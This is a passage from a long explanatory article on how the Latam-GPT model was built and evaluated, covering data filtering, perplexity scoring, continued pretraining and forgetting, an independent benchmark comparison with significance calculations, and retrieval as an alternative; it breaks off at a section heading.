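It is unclear how much of the Spanish dataset went into LatamGPT Corpus 1.0. The dataset takes up 1.2 terabytes, including each document's metadata. At four bytes per token, that is up to 300 billion tokens. The earlier estimate of 129 billion, which assumed 1,000 tokens per document, was therefore probably too low. The whole dataset could fill the corpus and leave no room for partner text, so the team presumably used only part of it, if any. Hugging Face listed the dataset's last update as December 2024, and the team may have built a better version since.

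A filter for educational quality also doesn't select for Latin American text. A history lesson from a school in Madrid should score as well as one from Lima. CENIA's data team sorts text by place of origin, but if it skipped that step here, the dataset would have brought in a lot of text from Spain.

### What quality filters throw away

The FineWeb team found that its classifier strongly favored pages about education and about history, culture and politics, which suits a model meant to learn about Latin America. But the classifier reduced the share of pages about film and theater, and about places and travel, which also contain a lot of local knowledge.

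It also favored formal writing. In the team's tests, models trained on filtered pages were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while models trained on unfiltered pages were better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. This evidence is all from English, and there seems to be no published equivalent for Chilean or Argentine Spanish, but the same thing could happen there. A forum thread in which Chileans argue about whether mustard belongs on a sopaipilla is full of cultural information, but a filter could remove it because it doesn't look like a lesson.

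Older filters had a similar bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which treats Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, summarizes the paper as finding that such filters favor writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups. Their scores also don't track other kinds of quality, such as whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer Prize.

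Simple rules can be just as selective. FineWeb drops documents if at least 67% of their lines are shorter than 30 characters or if very few lines end with punctuation. These rules remove menus and lists of keywords, but they would probably also remove song lyrics, many poems and some recipes. A toxicity classifier could misclassify *weón*, which can be an insult in Chile but is also how friends address each other. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of ten filters for English web text, notes continuing doubt about how well language identification handles different varieties of a language.

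Without a filter, a lot of advertising and spam would remain, though *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats the value of quality filters as an open question. Some developers rely on removing duplicates instead, but this can also lower quality. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 of its web snapshots, the text it kept from one 2013 snapshot was worse than the text it discarded, with more ads and badly formatted pages. Good pages often stay online for years, so they appear in many snapshots and look like duplicates.

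The text from Latam-GPT's partners is already formal, and an educational filter would make the corpus more so. A model trained on it may therefore learn the history of a festival well but learn much less about how people talk there.

### Perplexity and the Wayra model

The team also built a tool to measure how predictable a text is. Perplexity is the standard measure. If a document has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to token i after reading the ones before it, then

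perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4, the same as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. If the last token is instead an unfamiliar local word with a probability of 1/4,096, the perplexity rises to about 23.

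High perplexity can therefore come from garbled text or from a well-written story in a dialect that is rare in the model's training data. An ordinary filter would remove both, but a project meant to teach a model unfamiliar material should keep the story. Florez and the team seem to have had this in mind, since they describe the tool's purpose as estimating "data novelty" in their suggested citation.

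The tool is called Wayra, the Quechua word for wind. *WayraPPL* (Florez, 2025) describes a model with 55 million parameters, trained to estimate the perplexity that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters would give a text in Spanish, Portuguese or English. The two models rank documents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). Wayra can score 100 million documents in just under a day, while the larger model needs more than ten days.

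One limitation matters for long documents. Latam-GPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*, the tool's page on Hugging Face, gives a maximum input of 512 tokens, or about one page of a book, and the sample code cuts off the rest. Unless the team splits up long documents, a thesis gets its score from the title page and perhaps the acknowledgments. (The speeds on that page are also inconsistent. At 50,000 texts per second, 100,000 texts should take two seconds, but the page gives about two hours.)

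Using a small model to choose text for a large one is reasonable. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, 2025) found that selecting data with a 125-million-parameter model raised the average test performance of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 2.04 points.

Florez mainly proposes using Wayra for curriculum learning, presenting text in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. The evidence for this use is weaker. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes the method's success in pretraining as limited, although a different measure of difficulty, based on each example's effect on the model, did beat random order. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models to study curriculum learning, which they considered still underexplored. Florez reports that Wayra's ordering did better than ordering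 by length and than filtering with an older perplexity tool. Random order, the usual practice, would be a more important comparison.

The slides recommend using perplexity for curriculum learning, but it is unclear whether the team ordered Latam-GPT's training text by perplexity or used Wayra to remove any of it.

### Synthetic data for missing subjects

Filtering can't add text on subjects that have hardly any, so the team used synthetic data for them. Gabriela Arriagada, who leads the ethics group, told AP that the synthetic data was meant for underrepresented areas. bne IntelliNews counted it among the 8 terabytes that the project processed.

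CENIA has not published how much synthetic text it used, which model wrote it or which subjects it covers. For comparison, *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026) puts the synthetic share of pretraining data at 13% for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from Poolside. The same share of Latam-GPT's corpus would be about 39 billion tokens. However, developers can test synthetic code by running it, but they can't test a description of a Bolivian festival that way.

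The risk depends on how the team produced the text. One method is to have a model rewrite a real document more clearly or turn it into questions and answers, so that the facts come from the document. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers further trained a Brazilian model on Portuguese text that they had filtered, scored for relevance and partly rewritten in this way.

The other method is to have the model write from what it learned in training. This works worst on the subjects where CENIA needed help, because those are usually underrepresented in the model's training data. If a model has wrongly learned that Chileans eat sopaipillas with honey, it could generate a thousand differently worded paragraphs repeating that claim. Training on them would reinforce the mistake, and the varied wording would make it look well supported. CENIA's Rodrigo Durán warned about this weakness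 of synthetic data.

Stereotypes and tone can return in the same way, and they are harder to catch than a wrong ingredient. A reviewer can check whether a festival takes place in July, but has to compare many descriptions of it to notice that all of them are cheerful or that all of them mention ponchos. Even rewriting has this problem to some extent, because the model may replace regional expressions with standard ones. Synthetic data could have helped a lot if CENIA generated it from partners' documents and had people from the region review it. If CENIA relied on what Llama had already learned, the new text may mostly have repeated that.

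### Two phases of training

Florez describes training on 240 billion tokens of a "general blend", followed by 60 billion of a "high quality / QA blend", where QA means questions and answers. The total of 300 billion is evidently Corpus 1.0, rounded up, and the team planned to train the model on it once.

Training software processes the text in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once after each batch. Florez gives 3.75 million adjustments for Llama's original 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 4 million tokens per batch. With batches of the same size, Latam-GPT's general phase would have taken 60,000 adjustments and its second phase 15,000.

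The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. In its simplest form,

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how the model's error changes as that parameter changes. A high rate teaches the model new material faster but also does more damage to what it already knows. Florez's schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until it reaches zero.

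This plan closely follows Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, a study by researchers at Nvidia whose title also appears in the slides as a piece of advice. They took a model with 15 billion parameters that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained it on 300 billion more. They then averaged its scores on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding:

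| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| 300 billion tokens of the original mixture | 51.5 |
| 300 billion tokens with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| 250 billion tokens of the original mixture, then 50 billion with questions and answers | 54.3 |

Saving the questions and answers for the last phase worked best, though by less than a point. They made up 10% of that phase, and the rest was ordinary text. If Florez's team used the same proportion, Latam-GPT's second phase had about 6 billion tokens of questions and answers.

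Parmar and colleagues also tested when to switch, and got the best result by switching when the learning rate had dropped to a fifth of its starting value. On a cosine curve that ends at zero, this happens after roughly 211 billion of 300 billion tokens. Florez's switch comes at 240 billion, when a single curve would already be down to about a tenth. The team may have raised the rate for the second phase to compensate. The slides list that rate as 125% of itself, presumably an error for 125% of some other value.

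The mixture within each phase is the least documented part. For Spain's ALIA model, *ALIA 40b* reports that the developers initially halved the amount of English and computer code and doubled the text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. CENIA has not published any sampling weights, so it is unclear whether it used the same method to give Honduras or Paraguay more weight than their small collections would otherwise have.

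### How 2% of the data can matter

Although Corpus 1.0 makes up only about 2% of the text in Latam-GPT's two rounds of pretraining, its effect on the model could be considerably larger than that, for two reasons. The first is concentration. Suppose that 0.01% of Llama's training text, or 1.5 billion tokens, was about Honduras, and that the new corpus added 5 billion. The model would then have seen more than four times as much about Honduras as before, even though its training data as a whole grew by only 2%. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.)

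The second reason is timing. Each adjustment in the final phase changes parameters that earlier text helped to set, and no later pretraining text changes them back. The effect can be strong. In the Nvidia experiment, the questions and answers in the final phase came to about 5 billion tokens, or 0.06% of all the text used to train the model, and its average score was 2.8 points higher than with the original mixture alone. Some of that gain probably came from practice with the format of test questions, so it doesn't prove that the model learned many new facts.

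If the learning rate is low enough, even the text used last in training will have little effect on the model. The influence of Latam-GPT's regional data therefore depends on the learning rate, which CENIA has not clearly reported.

### What the model forgot

Continued pretraining can also make a model lose abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the model's parameters only to improve its predictions on the new text. Because the model uses the same parameters for different subjects, changes that help with Peruvian history can make it worse at algebra.

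In one clear case, Florez reported that accuracy on MMLU fell from 73% to 63% during the team's experiments. This is a large loss, since guessing would give about 25%.

It is less clear which model lost it. Meta (2024) lists 79.3% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 70B, the base of Latam-GPT, well above the team's starting point of 73%. The team may have tested the model differently, for instance without giving it example questions first. The figures may instead come from a smaller model. Meta lists 73.0% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in one type of test, and CENIA built a trial version with 8 billion parameters, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

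The drop is striking because Parmar and colleagues, using a similar recipe and the same amount of text, raised their model's MMLU score from 59.3% to 63.8%. The difference in data probably explains this. Nearly all of their text came from the same sources as the model's original training data, so it was unlikely to make the model forget what it had learned. CENIA did not have Meta's training data and built its corpus to be different from it. Parmar and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to very different settings.

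The team's remedy was replay, which means mixing in text similar to what the model learned from before. If r is the share of replayed text, the training goal becomes

total error = (1 − r) × error on new text + r × error on replayed text

so the algorithm can no longer improve on one by ruining the other. The team replayed text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). This was a sensible choice for protecting the MMLU score, because many of the test's subjects are scientific and regional text offers little practice in them. It would do less for other abilities, such as writing fluent English.

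Replay also leaves less room for regional text. At a share of 10%, 30 billion of the 300 billion tokens would be science text with no particular connection to Latin America. Since the two phases in the slides already add up to the full 297 billion tokens of Corpus 1.0, any replayed text in the final run was probably part of that total, and the amount of regional text would then be smaller. Other regional projects have disclosed this trade-off. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), on a model for Southeast Asia, describes a 150-billion-token mixture that includes reasoning examples and code to preserve general abilities, and publishes the weight of each component.

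### Which settings produced the released model

Florez's slides give several learning rates and several results, but they connect few of them. This is how they fit together:

| In the slides | What goes with it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU falls from 73% to 63% | The team's own test | Model size, learning rate and data |
| Learning rate of 10⁻⁴ | A run tested on MMLU and HellaSwag | Whether it used any replay |
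| Learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ | Runs with STEM replay, on the same tests | The share of replayed text |
| Learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ | The plan for the 240 and 60 billion tokens | Any test result |
| Average accuracy gain of 9% to 16% | Continued pretraining in general | The model that achieved it |

HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

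The last row is easy to misread because the slide puts the gain next to Latam-GPT's own budget. The numbers match those of Parmar and colleagues, who reported a 9% improvement over training on the original mixture, and 16% over the starting model after a trillion tokens. They are almost certainly Nvidia's results for its 15-billion-parameter model, not evidence that Latam-GPT improved.

The drop to 63% probably came from the run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, since that is the highest rate and the only one with no mention of replay. The runs with replay used rates 10 and 100 times lower, so even if they preserved more of the model's general knowledge, it would be hard to tell whether replay or the lower rate was responsible. A run at 10⁻⁵ without replay would separate the two effects.

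The planned learning rates are even stranger. Another slide recommends a high initial rate, but 10⁻⁷ is 1/1,500 of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ that Florez gives for Llama's original training. At that rate, the regional text might hardly have changed the model. The figures may be typing errors or belong to an early plan the team later dropped.

CENIA could clear up much of this by releasing the version of the model from after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning. As of July 2026, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page had only the fine-tuned version and Wayra. vgaraujov's independent evaluation found that the released model was also weaker than Meta's instruction-tuned Llama on most general tests, but it could not show which stage was responsible without the intermediate version. The slides list a further stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model card mentions only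 continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the team probably left that stage for a later version.

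## What the regional data did to the model's knowledge

CENIA released Latam-GPT without test scores, so the best evidence of what the model gained comes from one independent comparison in June 2026. Latam-GPT answered slightly more questions about Latin America correctly than Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but it did much worse on most tests of general ability. It is unclear how much of the small gain in regional knowledge came from the regional text.

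The comparison used two question sets from the Latam-GPT team, CHOCLO and Trueque. (*Choclo* is corn on the cob in much of South America, and *trueque* means barter.)

### How the team made CHOCLO

CHOCLO's questions are machine-generated. The team began with popular entities related to Latin America in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and built a knowledge graph from them, according to Florez. A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, for example:

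memela → traditional dish of → Puebla

Hiding the last item turns the fact into the question "In which Mexican state is the memela a traditional dish?" This example comes from LatamQA, the test by Karmim and colleagues. CHOCLO's questions are probably similar.

Florez gives a total of 200,000 questions and answers, but the released set has 104,847. The reason for the difference is unclear, though the team may have deleted faulty questions or kept some back. The questions cover food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures, at three levels of difficulty.

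CHOCLO requires a model to write its own answers, whereas LatamQA is multiple choice. Guessing therefore scores close to zero on CHOCLO, so a score of 40% there is not comparable to 40% on LatamQA.

A program can easily generate many questions, but any mistake in Wikidata becomes a mistake in the answer key. The program also does not account for which facts people in the region care about.

### How Trueque came from a chat service

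For six months, the team collected questions and answers for Trueque from Latin American users of Copuchat, its live chat service. Florez reports that the team collected 2,000 pairs and cleaned and filtered each one. The beta version contains 500 pairs, which people have reviewed.

These questions are a better guide to what users want to know, but the people who volunteered to chat with a new AI service are unlikely to be typical of the region. It is also unclear whether the reference answers came from the users or the chatbot. If a chatbot drafted them, models with a similar style could have an advantage.

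### Araujo's comparison of four models

Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who posts as vgaraujov, ran the independent comparison. It includes Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base model. The other two models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, are about two years newer than Llama and less than half its size.

Araujo asked every question in Spanish. For CHOCLO and Trueque, an OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. These are the scores, in percent except for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale from 0 to 100:

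| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| CHOCLO, intermediate | | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
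| MGSM (grade-school math) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

Gemma scored below chance on HeadQA. Araujo ran the test three times with about the same result and treats the low score as a fault in the testing rather than a measure of Gemma's knowledge.

Araujo is independent of the project but co-wrote a 2021 paper with Álvaro Soto, now CENIA's director, and Marcelo Mendoza, who led CENIA's work on test questions. This connection isn't a strong reason to doubt the scores, which are hardly flattering to CENIA. The model and both question sets are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work.

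An earlier post by Araujo, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, has the same scores but leaves out Trueque. It treats Llama Instruct as the "base" of Latam-GPT and concludes that continued pretraining produced both the regional gain and the general losses. The later post corrects this. Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct are separate adaptations of one base model, which makes it much harder to tell what caused their differences.

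### Whether chance explains the gains

Each test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given slightly different scores. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

and differences smaller than about two standard errors could easily be chance. For Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct on CHOCLO,

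SE = √[(0.395 × 0.605 + 0.376 × 0.624) / 104,847] ≈ 0.0021,

or 0.21 percentage points. The gain of 1.9 points is about nine times that, so chance is not a believable explanation. The 95% range for the gain is about 1.5 to 2.3 points.

On Trueque the same calculation gives

SE = √[(0.542 × 0.458 + 0.516 × 0.484) / 500] ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. The gain there is 2.6 points, which amounts to 13 more correct answers out of 500. The 95% range runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 8.8, so Trueque doesn't show whether Latam-GPT knows more than Llama Instruct. Gemma's lead of 12.8 points over Latam-GPT is about four standard errors and almost certainly real.

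The formula assumes that the two models answered separate sets of questions, but they answered the same ones. This makes the comparison more precise if the models tend to get the same questions right. Even so, a lead of 13 questions would be convincing only if there were no more than about 44 questions, out of 500, that exactly one model got right. That is unlikely for models that each get about half of them right.

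If the graph produced several CHOCLO questions about the same dish or person, a model may get most of them right or most of them wrong, so the benchmark would have fewer independent questions than its total. But even if the questions came in groups of ten that a model always got all right or all wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points, still less than the gain.

Araujo ran each model only once on each set. A second run could easily reverse the order of Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct on Trueque, but it would make little difference on CHOCLO.

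Bias in the judge, gpt-5.4-mini, is a more serious worry for CHOCLO, because asking more questions reduces random error but not a consistent bias. Suppose the judge wrongly rejected one in 20 of Llama's correct answers, perhaps because they were long or hedged, but accepted similar answers from Latam-GPT. That alone would create a gap of 1.9 points. The best check would be for people to grade a few hundred answers on which the two models received different marks. Araujo, who used only part of CHOCLO's own scoring method, describes the scores as internally consistent rather than official.

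The gain, if real, is modest. Latam-GPT answered about 2,000 more questions correctly than Llama Instruct, an increase of 5%, but still got three in five wrong. Relative to Llama's score, the gain was about 5% at each level of difficulty. There is therefore no sign that the regional data helped most with obscure facts, although the project's argument about rare words implies that the effect should be largest there.

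### Why the newer models did worse on CHOCLO

Araujo says Gemma and Qwen scored low on CHOCLO because facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions "were simply never in their training data". This is hard to believe, because CHOCLO was made from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and it would be surprising if Google and Alibaba had left Wikipedia out.

More likely, the facts appeared too rarely in training for these models to retain them. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) give this explanation for models' weak knowledge of Latin America in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*. A single Wikipedia article may not be enough for a model to retain a fact. Model size probably matters too, since Latam-GPT has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma or Qwen.

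Llama Instruct's scores support this. Without any of CENIA's data, it beat Gemma by 6.3 points on CHOCLO and Qwen by 10.5. Latam-GPT beat them by 8.2 and 12.4 points, so Llama already had about 77% of the lead over Gemma and 85% of the lead over Qwen without the regional text. Of the three comparisons, only the one with Llama bears on what CENIA added.

The Trueque result also counts against Araujo's explanation, because a model that had never trained on facts about Latin America is unlikely to have won by 12.8 points. Gemma may be better at the questions people ask than at the catalogue-like facts in a knowledge graph. It may also do better on questions about recent events because it is newer. Both Gemma and Qwen ran with their reasoning mode off, so their scores could be higher in normal use.

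CHOCLO's reliance on Wikipedia also makes Latam-GPT's own score harder to interpret. Context listed Wikipedia entries among the project's training text. If LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 includes the articles behind CHOCLO, some of the gain may come from extra training on Wikipedia, which CENIA could have done without any partners. Anything a Peruvian library contributed that Wikipedia doesn't cover could not raise the score directly. So the gain may not show how much the model learned from the partners' texts.

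### What the missing checkpoint would show

The project has not released the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Without it, nobody outside the project can measure the effect of the corpus separately from the effect of fine-tuning.

Latam-GPT differs from Llama Instruct in two ways: it trained on the regional corpus, and CENIA rather than Meta did the fine-tuning. If C is the effect of the corpus on a score, and F is the effect of each organization's fine-tuning, then

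difference in scores = C + F(CENIA) − F(Meta)

On CHOCLO the difference is 1.9 points, but many combinations of corpus and fine-tuning effects could produce it. If CENIA's fine-tuning had no effect and Meta's lowered Llama's score by 2 points, the corpus contributed almost nothing (C = −0.1). If Meta's instead raised the score by 3 points, the corpus contributed 4.9 points.

CENIA's fine-tuning could well have had an effect. The model card on Hugging Face lists better "performance on regional tasks" as one of the fine-tuning's aims. Featherless' *latamgpt 1b sft* (2026) describes a much smaller model, also based on Llama, whose fine-tuning data included Ibero-American questions and answers and Chilean conversations. It is unclear whether Latam-GPT's fine-tuning used the same examples, but such data can teach a model regional facts and give it practice in answering short factual questions.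 Fine-tuning Latam-GPT on questions built like CHOCLO's would by itself raise its score, but there is no evidence that the team did so.

The same uncertainty applies to the losses. Latam-GPT scored 15.7 points lower than Llama Instruct on MMLU-ProX (about 24 standard errors) and 10 points lower on MGSM (about three standard errors). The two models scored about the same on HeadQA. Araujo suspects that continued pretraining caused catastrophic forgetting, which is plausible because MMLU scores also dropped in the team's own experiments.

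Araujo's main argument for this is that fine-tuning should have raised the score. Meta's fine-tuning took Llama 3.1 70B from 79.3% to 83.6% on MMLU, a related test, so a large drop suggests that the earlier stage lowered the score. But those figures only show how well Meta's fine-tuning worked. CENIA started from the base model and had to do its own fine-tuning, probably with fewer or weaker examples. Some of the 15.7 points may come from Meta's fine-tuning, which Latam-GPT never had.

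Format could also explain some of the loss. On MMLU-ProX and MGSM, a model must write out its answer in a form that the testing program can find, and a correct answer in the wrong form counts as an error. Latam-GPT is sensitive to format. According to the model card, changing its chat settings can make answers worse or end them incorrectly. A user also reported on LatamGPT's Hugging Face page that the model got stuck repeating one of its chat-format markers. The team updated the model on 8 June, a week after the release, and it is unclear which version Araujo tested.

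HeadQA is the one general test on which Latam-GPT kept up. The testing program scores it from the probability the model gives to each option, so the model doesn't have to write anything. That may be why it kept up, but the medical material in its training corpus could explain the result equally well.

Other projects have measured the effect of continued pretraining more directly. AI Singapore's *Llama SEA LION v3 70B* reports test results for a Southeast Asian language model made by continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Because training started from Meta's fine-tuned model, anyone can compare the two models without a second round of fine-tuning confounding the comparison. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters became substantially worse at math after training on a 50-billion-token mixture that was 70% Finnish and contained no mathematics.

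With CENIA's checkpoint, researchers could measure C by giving the checkpoint and the original Llama 3.1 70B the same questions, with a few worked examples in place of fine-tuning, and comparing the results. This wouldn't show whether the partner texts mattered more than the web pages. To find that out, CENIA would have to train again with one of them left out. At Florez's prices, that would cost up to $360,000 for the full model, but only about $41,000 for one with 8 billion parameters, a size the team has already built.

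### Official results and newer models

The team has probably run its own tests. Florez's slides include a chart of results on a "Latam-GPT Benchmark" for models with 20 billion to a trillion parameters, but not the number of questions or the scoring method. In June the project's Hugging Face page, Latam-GPT, offered a tool for testing models called Eval Runner but showed no scores.

LatamQA would be a helpful third test because a largely separate team made it. Karmim and colleagues thank the Latam-GPT team for sharing its model's results, but the LatamQA table still has no scores for Latam-GPT. No official scores for the released model seem to have come out by early December 2026.

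Today's leading commercial models also seem to have no published CHOCLO or Trueque scores. They would very likely beat Latam-GPT on Trueque, since Gemma already does by a wide margin with 31 billion parameters. Their CHOCLO scores are harder to predict. If Llama beat Gemma on CHOCLO mainly because it is larger, the largest models should do well on it too, and Latam-GPT's first place would hold only among the four models that Araujo chose.

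### Portuguese and differences between countries

All of Araujo's tests were in Spanish, so there is no evidence that Latam-GPT's knowledge improved in Portuguese, where other models tend to be weaker. In Poulenard and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model scored 60.1% on LatamQA's literature questions in Spanish but 53.4% on a separate set in Portuguese. Latam-GPT's knowledge in English is also untested, although the model supports the language.

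No one has published scores by country either. At the launch, TVR reported that the model could answer questions representative of each country. CHOCLO covers many countries, so it could test this claim roughly. If its questions were spread evenly over 20 places, each would have about 5,200, and the margin of error for one country would be about 1.9 points, as large as the model's overall gain. A country with 500 questions would have a margin of about 6 points. A breakdown by country could therefore reveal a large improvement for Honduras or a large loss for Cuba, but it could not reliably detect small changes.

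The 1.9-point gain could be even across the region, or it could reflect a large gain for Brazil and Mexico and none for the countries without partner institutions.

### Dialect and unwritten knowledge

CHOCLO and Trueque test whether an answer is right, not how the model phrases it, so a model could do well on both and still write in the Spanish of Spain. For example, an answer for an Argentine reader gets the same mark with *vos tenés* as with *tú tienes*.

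*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) provides a suitable vocabulary test. It covers ten models, including Gemma 4 31B, but not Latam-GPT. Scores can differ widely between countries. Gemma scored 0.77 for Spain and 0.42 for Equatorial Guinea, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.65 and 0.21 for the same two countries. Running the same test on Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct would show whether Latam-GPT handles regional words better than Llama does.

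Tests based on Wikipedia also measure little of the knowledge that people pass on by speech or practice. Poulenard and colleagues used eight categories of LatamQA and found 1,306 articles on music but only 140 on crafts. They describe their benchmark as measuring Latin American culture "as Wikipedia records it", and the same is probably true of CHOCLO. Trueque could include more everyday knowledge, but its 500 questions are too few to test any one subject in much depth.

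When asked what a memela is, a model that answers "I don't know" also gets the same score as one that makes up a recipe, though the made-up recipe does more harm. Models tend to make up answers when their knowledge of a subject is limited, according to Poulenard and colleagues. Latam-GPT got about 63,000 of CHOCLO's questions wrong, and it is unclear how many of those answers were "I don't know."

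### Whether stereotypes became less common

AFP reported that CENIA's stated aims at the launch included combating "prejudices". Neither CHOCLO nor Trueque measures prejudice. A model can correctly identify the memela as coming from Puebla and still suggest worse-paid jobs to Mexicans, and the experiment with Gemini and web search suggests that stereotyping can even increase as knowledge improves.

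A test of portrayal would need open-ended requests. Researchers could ask Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct to describe a typical family in each of the 20 places, and count how often each model repeats the same few images. They could also ask for career advice for people who differ only in nationality. Mora-Reyes and colleagues already have 54 questions with answers from Latin Americans, so an easy way to check whether Latam-GPT also uses a cheerful tone when discussing corruption would be to compare its answers with those.

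## Other ways to use the regional data

Latam-GPT gained a little regional knowledge and seems to have lost some general ability, so CENIA might have done better to use its data differently. Any model could search the same text when someone asks a question, or other developers could train their models on it. Vladimir Araujo, who ran the independent tests, suspects that the data will outlast the model. CENIA's directors gave reasons for training a model regardless of its scores.

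### Araujo's case for the corpus

Araujo argues that models go out of date quickly as strong new open models appear, while a good collection of regional text stays useful. Latam-GPT's base model dates from 2024, and Araujo writes in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that a project that adapts a base model is limited by that model's capabilities.

Araujo suggests several ways to use the data without another round of pretraining. A program could look up relevant documents and give them to a model with the question. Users could include examples in their requests, developers could do lighter fine-tuning, and AI agents could call a separate tool for cultural questions. All of these could work with whichever model is best at the time.

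Models do age, but that doesn't rule out training. At Florez's prices, CENIA could repeat the continued pretraining on a newer base of the same size for about $360,000 in computing. Data also ages, though at different rates. A history of Colombia stays useful longer than a guide to Chile's health system. Araujo relies mainly on Latam-GPT's first place on CHOCLO, but Llama accounts for most of that lead, so the result is weak evidence about the corpus.

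### CENIA's reasons for training a model

The first reason is to develop local skills. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, told WIRED that Latin American academics have few chances to work closely with large models, and compared this to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. In El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa*, CENIA's executive director, Rodrigo Durán, also described the aim as developing local capabilities.

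The experience gained is probably CENIA's best argument, because people learn to train a 70-billion-parameter model mainly by doing it. The team learned something even from the run that lowered the MMLU score. Rivero says the project gave hundreds of technologists and data scientists practical training, but doesn't detail what they learned.

Keeping those people is harder. Brookings warned that many of the region's best AI researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, asked how long the project could rely on people who may be volunteering their time, and noted that CENIA had not explained how it would fund later work.

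CENIA also wanted a model that researchers could inspect. Durán told El Cronista that anyone would be able to study, replicate and change it. But researchers could already download and study Llama 3.1. Latam-GPT would add much more if they could compare the model before and after the regional training and look up the documents behind a change. To do this, they need the unreleased checkpoint and corpus. Replicating the training also requires the corpus.

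The third reason is to depend less on foreign companies. Soto told WIRED that the region could not wait for others to ask what it needs. Science minister Aldo Valle warned at the launch that Latin America could lose a significant part of its traditions by being a "passive user" of AI, the Buenos Aires Times reported. Florez argues on economic grounds that whoever owns the models captures the productivity gains, while everyone else pays to use them.

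A ministry that runs Latam-GPT on its own machines is protected from price rises and from a company retiring the model, as it would be with any other open-weight model. But CENIA itself still relies on Llama and Azure. According to Levy Daniel, Copuchat, the chat service that collected questions for Trueque, also runs on OpenAI's models.

Levy Daniel expects most people to keep choosing the dominant models, which would leave Latin America a consumer of AI. Rivero would instead compare the project with the alternative of only buying AI from elsewhere. By that standard, a team that can adapt whatever base model is available is valuable even if few people ever use Latam-GPT. The team's independence would be limited, though, because it would still need someone else's base model.

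### How retrieval works

Araujo's first suggestion, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's parameters alone. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage:

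similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is a passage's. The result is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The program then adds the most similar passages to the request, and the model can use them in its answer. A model that wrongly associates sopaipillas with honey could still answer correctly if the request included a passage about pumpkin dough. The model itself doesn't change, so it doesn't lose other skills, such as algebra.

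The program can also search a knowledge graph like the one behind CHOCLO. A graph takes up less space in the request and is easier to inspect and correct, but it leaves out whatever the extraction missed.

### Text against a knowledge graph

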